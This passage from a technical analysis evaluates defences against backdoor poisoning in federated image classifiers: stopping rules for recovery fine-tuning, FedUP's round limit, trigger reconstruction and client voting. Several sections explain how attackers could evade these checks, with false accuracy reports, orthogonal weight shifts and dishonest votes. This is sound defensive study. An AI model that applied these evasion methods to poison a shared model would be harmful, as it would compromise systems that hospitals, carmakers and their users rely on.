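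Stopping early sometimes reduces accuracy considerably. In *Beyond Fixed Rounds* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), largely the same researchers trained a skin lesion classifier on non-IID data. A patience rule based on validation error stopped training at round 29, with a test accuracy of 44.9%, and one based on validation accuracy stopped it at round 39, with 47.2%. A new rule that used no validation data let training continue to round 79, and test accuracy reached 58.3%.

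The new rule measures how far the model's weights have moved. Let $\delta_r$ be the distance between the weights after round $r$ and the starting weights. The server computes the growth rate

$$g_r = \frac{|\delta_r - \delta_{r-1}|}{\delta_{r-1}}$$

and stops when it has stayed below a threshold for a set number of consecutive rounds. In the skin-lesion test, the threshold was 1% and the number of rounds was ten.

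For recovery rounds, the starting point would be the pruned model. The server could calculate the growth rate even under secure aggregation, because the calculation requires only the global model. But the first growth rate is available only after round 2, and these settings require ten low growth rates, so the server could not stop before round 11. For a short recovery, it would need to require fewer.

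The growth rate can also stay low after a large change. Suppose the model has moved a distance of 10 from its starting point, and an attacker then moves it by 1, a tenth of that distance, at right angles to that path. The new distance is $\sqrt{10^2+1^2} \approx 10.05$, so the growth rate is 0.5% and the round counts as stable.

After each recovery round, clients could also report the model's accuracy on their own data, as Wu and colleagues suggest for the pruning stage. Attackers have a reason to lie, because false improvements would keep the rounds going. With ten clients, one attacker that reports 50% at first and adds five points every round raises the average by half a point per round for ten rounds, and four such attackers raise it by two points per round.

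The median is harder to manipulate than the average, but only slightly when there are many attackers. If four of ten clients report 100%, the median lies between the two highest honest reports, and if they report 0%, it lies between the two lowest. Honest reports can differ widely on non-IID data, so attackers can still shift the median a lot. Secure aggregation would make manipulation easier, because it gives the server only the sum of the reports, from which it can compute the average but not the median. Even honest reports will tend to be too high if clients test the model on images they trained it on.

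### Running no recovery rounds at all

The server can also keep the pruned model as it is, or go straight to zeroing extreme weights. To judge whether this is better, it helps to combine clean accuracy and attack success in one number. Liu and colleagues scored a defence by subtracting attack success from clean accuracy. Applied to Wu and colleagues' averages, with pruning and zeroing in both cases, the score gives a different answer for each dataset:

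| Dataset | Score without fine-tuning | Score with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.4 − 8.4 = 86.0 | 96.9 − 4.7 = 92.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.5 − 1.9 = 80.6 | 86.4 − 6.4 = 80.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 71.1 − 13.0 = 58.1 | 71.5 − 32.7 = 38.8 |

Fine-tuning improved the score for all 18 attacks on MNIST but for only one of nine on CIFAR-10, the attack that made the model classify trucks as frogs. On Fashion-MNIST, the average score was almost the same with and without fine-tuning, but fine-tuning raised the score for five attacks and lowered it for four. The largest drop, almost nine points, was for the attack that made the model classify ankle boots as sneakers.

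The score treats a point of attack success as exactly as bad as a point of lost accuracy, which is an arbitrary choice. A more general version gives attack success a weight $\lambda$:

$$\text{score} = \text{clean accuracy} - \lambda \times \text{attack success}$$

Each cell in the next table shows the score without fine-tuning, then with it.

| Dataset | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 5$ |
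|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.6 / 96.4 | 86.0 / 92.2 | 52.4 / 73.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 82.3 / 85.8 | 80.6 / 80.0 | 73.0 / 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.8 / 68.2 | 58.1 / 38.8 | 6.1 / −92.0 |

On MNIST, fine-tuning is worthwhile at any weight $\lambda$ on attack success, because it raised average accuracy and lowered average attack success. On Fashion-MNIST, it added 3.9 points of accuracy but also 4.5 points of attack success, so it is worthwhile only if $\lambda$ is below $3.9/4.5 \approx 0.87$. On CIFAR-10, the limit is $0.4/19.7 \approx 0.02$.

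A sensible weight $\lambda$ depends on how often attackers use the trigger and how much harm each successful attack does. If one input in 1,000 contains the trigger and a successful attack does $k$ times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, $\lambda$ is about $k/1000$. At that trigger rate, fine-tuning would be worthwhile for the CIFAR-10 model only if $k$ were below about 20, and for the Fashion-MNIST model only if $k$ were below about 870. A company whose model sorts holiday photographs might therefore fine-tune in cases where a hospital or a carmaker should not.

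A real server can't calculate these scores, but it can estimate how much accuracy it could regain. Pruning lowered average accuracy by 5.3 points on Fashion-MNIST but by only 0.5 on CIFAR-10, a loss too small to measure reliably with 1,000 images. Skipping fine-tuning whenever pruning had lowered accuracy by less than two points would have been the right choice on CIFAR-10. That threshold is easy to pick after seeing the results, so it needs testing on other data. The principle is still sound, because when little accuracy can be regained, there is little reason to give attackers more rounds.

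### FedUP's limit on recovery rounds

If the server does run recovery rounds, it would help to know in advance how many it should need. Romandini and colleagues propose an upper limit for FedUP:

$$R_P \;\le\; \lceil R^* \times P \rceil$$

Here $R_P$ is the number of recovery rounds, $R^*$ is the number of rounds needed to retrain the model from scratch, $P$ is the share of weights that the server prunes, and the brackets mean rounding up. If retraining takes 46 rounds and the server prunes 10% of the weights, the limit is 5 rounds (4.6 rounded up). In the experiment with these values, recovery took three rounds.

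The formula is reasonable at the extremes. A model that has lost no weights needs no recovery, and one that has lost all of them needs full retraining. Between these points, the formula rests on the assumption that a model that has lost 10% of its weights needs at most 10% of the training to recover. Romandini and colleagues do not prove this, and it is doubtful for FedUP, which deliberately removes influential weights. The most influential 10% could easily hold much more than 10% of what the model has learned.

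The paper states that the limit holds in all cases, but one of its results appears to break it. The table shows four CIFAR-10 experiments with 20 clients, six of them malicious. In label flipping, attackers mislabel some of their training images without adding a trigger.

| Attack and data | Retraining rounds | Weights pruned | Limit | Recovery rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, IID | 46 | 10% | 5 | 3 |
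| Backdoor, non-IID | 56 | 3% | 2 | 2 |
| Label flipping, IID | 42 | 11% | 5 | 2 |
| Label flipping, non-IID | 75 | 3% | 3 | 4 |

In the last row, $75 \times 0.03 = 2.25$, which gives a limit of three rounds, but recovery took four. Rounding in the published table can't explain the extra round, since the true share would have to be above 4% to raise the limit to four. One of the printed numbers may be wrong.

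The limit holds in the other 29 of the 30 main experiments. With IID data, recovery always finished at least one round before the limit. In nine of the 15 experiments with non-IID data, recovery took every round the limit allowed, so the formula is closer to an estimate than to a safe maximum.

The limit on fine-tuning rounds also looks too low for one of the tests in which the server excluded an honest client by mistake. In that test, which used non-IID data and pruned 3% of the weights, recovery took five rounds. The limit would reach five only if retraining took more than 133 rounds, but retraining took 47 in the corresponding experiment without the mistake.

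The bigger practical problem is that the server doesn't know $R^*$. Finding it would mean retraining the model, which FedUP is supposed to avoid. The server could use the length of the original training as a rough substitute. A fixed number of rounds would be simpler, and five would have been enough in all 30 main experiments and in the tests with a wrongly excluded client. These experiments used small networks and easy datasets, so larger models may well need more rounds.

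Neither figure applies to Wu and colleagues' procedure. It prunes the least active neurons, so the share of pruned neurons is a poor measure of how much the model has to relearn.

### Reconstructing the trigger

A stopping rule can respond to the backdoor only if the server has some evidence about it. The most direct way to get this evidence is to search for the trigger. For each label, the server looks for a small change that makes the model assign that label to images from other classes. If the search finds a change that works more often as the rounds continue, the server can stop and return to an earlier model.

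Dunnett and colleagues show what such a stopping rule could look like. They assume the defender has reconstructed the trigger and can add it to every clean image. The defender fine-tunes on the images with and without the trigger, all correctly labeled, and can therefore check the model's error on both. They acknowledge that their method does not apply when the defender can't reproduce the trigger faithfully.

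Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, test trigger reconstruction in decentralised learning. Each participant searches for triggers in the models it receives from its neighbours, using at most one validation image per class. On non-IID data, this produces many false alarms. For example, a model trained mostly on trucks is already biased towards predicting "truck", so a small change to an image of something else can be enough to make the model label it as a truck.

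Participants filter out the false alarms by comparing the triggers they found in the same model. When a backdoor is real, different participants find similar patterns in the same part of the image, while false alarms look random. With this check, attack success fell from over 70% to below 7%, and clean accuracy stayed within five points of that of a defence given the attackers' identities.

A federated server could have several clients search the global model for a backdoor after each recovery round. Attackers among them could claim to have found nothing or support a false alarm, so Biswas and colleagues require agreement from more participants than the expected number of attackers.

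The search may still miss the backdoor. Biswas and colleagues focus on small patches, and other triggers are harder to reconstruct. TrojAI, a large US research programme on detecting backdoors, tested different kinds of model in repeated rounds. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), trigger reconstruction worked acceptably in more than half of those rounds. The method's weaknesses listed in the report include heavy computation and difficulty with multiple triggers for the same label or triggers that look like ordinary patterns. Neural Cleanse, which relies on reconstruction, had already failed almost completely in Wu and colleagues' test on Fashion-MNIST.

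A consistent pattern that grows stronger from round to round is a good reason to stop fine-tuning, but the absence of one doesn't justify continuing.

### Retuning a copy of the model

The server could also copy the pruned model, train the copy briefly on a few poisoned images, and measure how quickly the backdoor returns, as Min and colleagues did. But this test needs the real trigger. With an invented trigger, it would measure only how easily the model learns a new backdoor.

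The server might be able to check for remnants of the backdoor by retraining one copy of the model with a reconstructed trigger and another with an invented trigger of similar size. If the first copy learned its trigger much faster, the model probably still contained part of the old backdoor. Like any other use of reconstruction, this test could fail if the reconstructed trigger were too inaccurate to revive the backdoor.

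Testing how easily a backdoor can be revived would be more useful before the recovery rounds than during them, because the result would show how vulnerable the model is to further poisoning rather than whether attackers are currently poisoning it. If the backdoor proved easy to revive, the server could skip the recovery rounds or prune again.

### Watching the clients' updates

Detectors of malicious updates could provide another signal. Two recent ones do not need clean data from the clients' distribution. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) describes a detector that uses only the clients' updates and a record of their past behaviour. *Coward* (2025) describes a watermark-based detector for a server whose only data differs from the clients' data.

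Both detectors are meant to keep malicious updates out of the model, but a server could also use them to end the recovery when suspicious updates become more common. Neither works under ordinary secure aggregation, because the server has to see each client's update or model. The first also requires the server to recognise the same client across rounds. A few recovery rounds provide little history, so the server would have to keep its records from the original training.

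### Letting clients vote on each new model

*BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) uses clients' data to check the global model rather than the individual updates, so it works with secure aggregation. After each round, the server sends the new model and a series of earlier ones to randomly chosen clients. Each client measures two error rates for every class: the share of its images that belong to the class but get another label, and the share that wrongly get this label. If these rates change much more than they did between earlier models, the client votes to reject the new model. If enough clients vote to reject it, the server goes back to the previous model.

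In a test on CIFAR-10, ten clients voted each round, and five votes were enough to reject a model. With a history of about 20 models, the clients caught every attack and wrongly rejected 2% to 3% of honest rounds. When the server alone checked the model on its own data, it also caught every attack but wrongly rejected 11% to 19% of honest rounds. The clients' varied data evidently made the check more reliable.

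For recovery rounds, a rejection could be a signal to stop, but the conditions would be much less favourable than in this test:

- The global model had already settled at over 90% accuracy. A pruned model improves quickly at first, so honest rounds also change the error rates a lot. Andreina and colleagues warn that this causes false alarms early in training.
- A recovery of ten rounds is too short to build up a history of 20 models. With a history of about ten, the method still caught most attacks on CIFAR-10, but it missed every attack on a handwriting dataset.
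- The attacker tried to plant the backdoor in a single round. An attacker who strengthens it slightly in each round might never cause a sudden change.
- The backdoor on CIFAR-10 affected cars in front of a striped background, and the one on the handwriting dataset affected a whole class. A small pixel trigger may have less effect on the error rates for ordinary images.

The vote also has to withstand dishonest voters. Rejecting a model must require more votes than the number of clients who might wrongly vote against a good model, but no more than the number who will correctly vote against a bad one. If two of ten voters are attackers and one honest client judges wrongly, up to three votes may be wrong and seven will be right, so the threshold can be anywhere from four to seven votes.

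Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment has four attackers among ten clients. If one honest client is also mistaken, five votes may be wrong and only five will be right, so no vote threshold works. All six honest clients would have to judge every model correctly, but on non-IID data some of them may have no images of the class that the backdoor affects.
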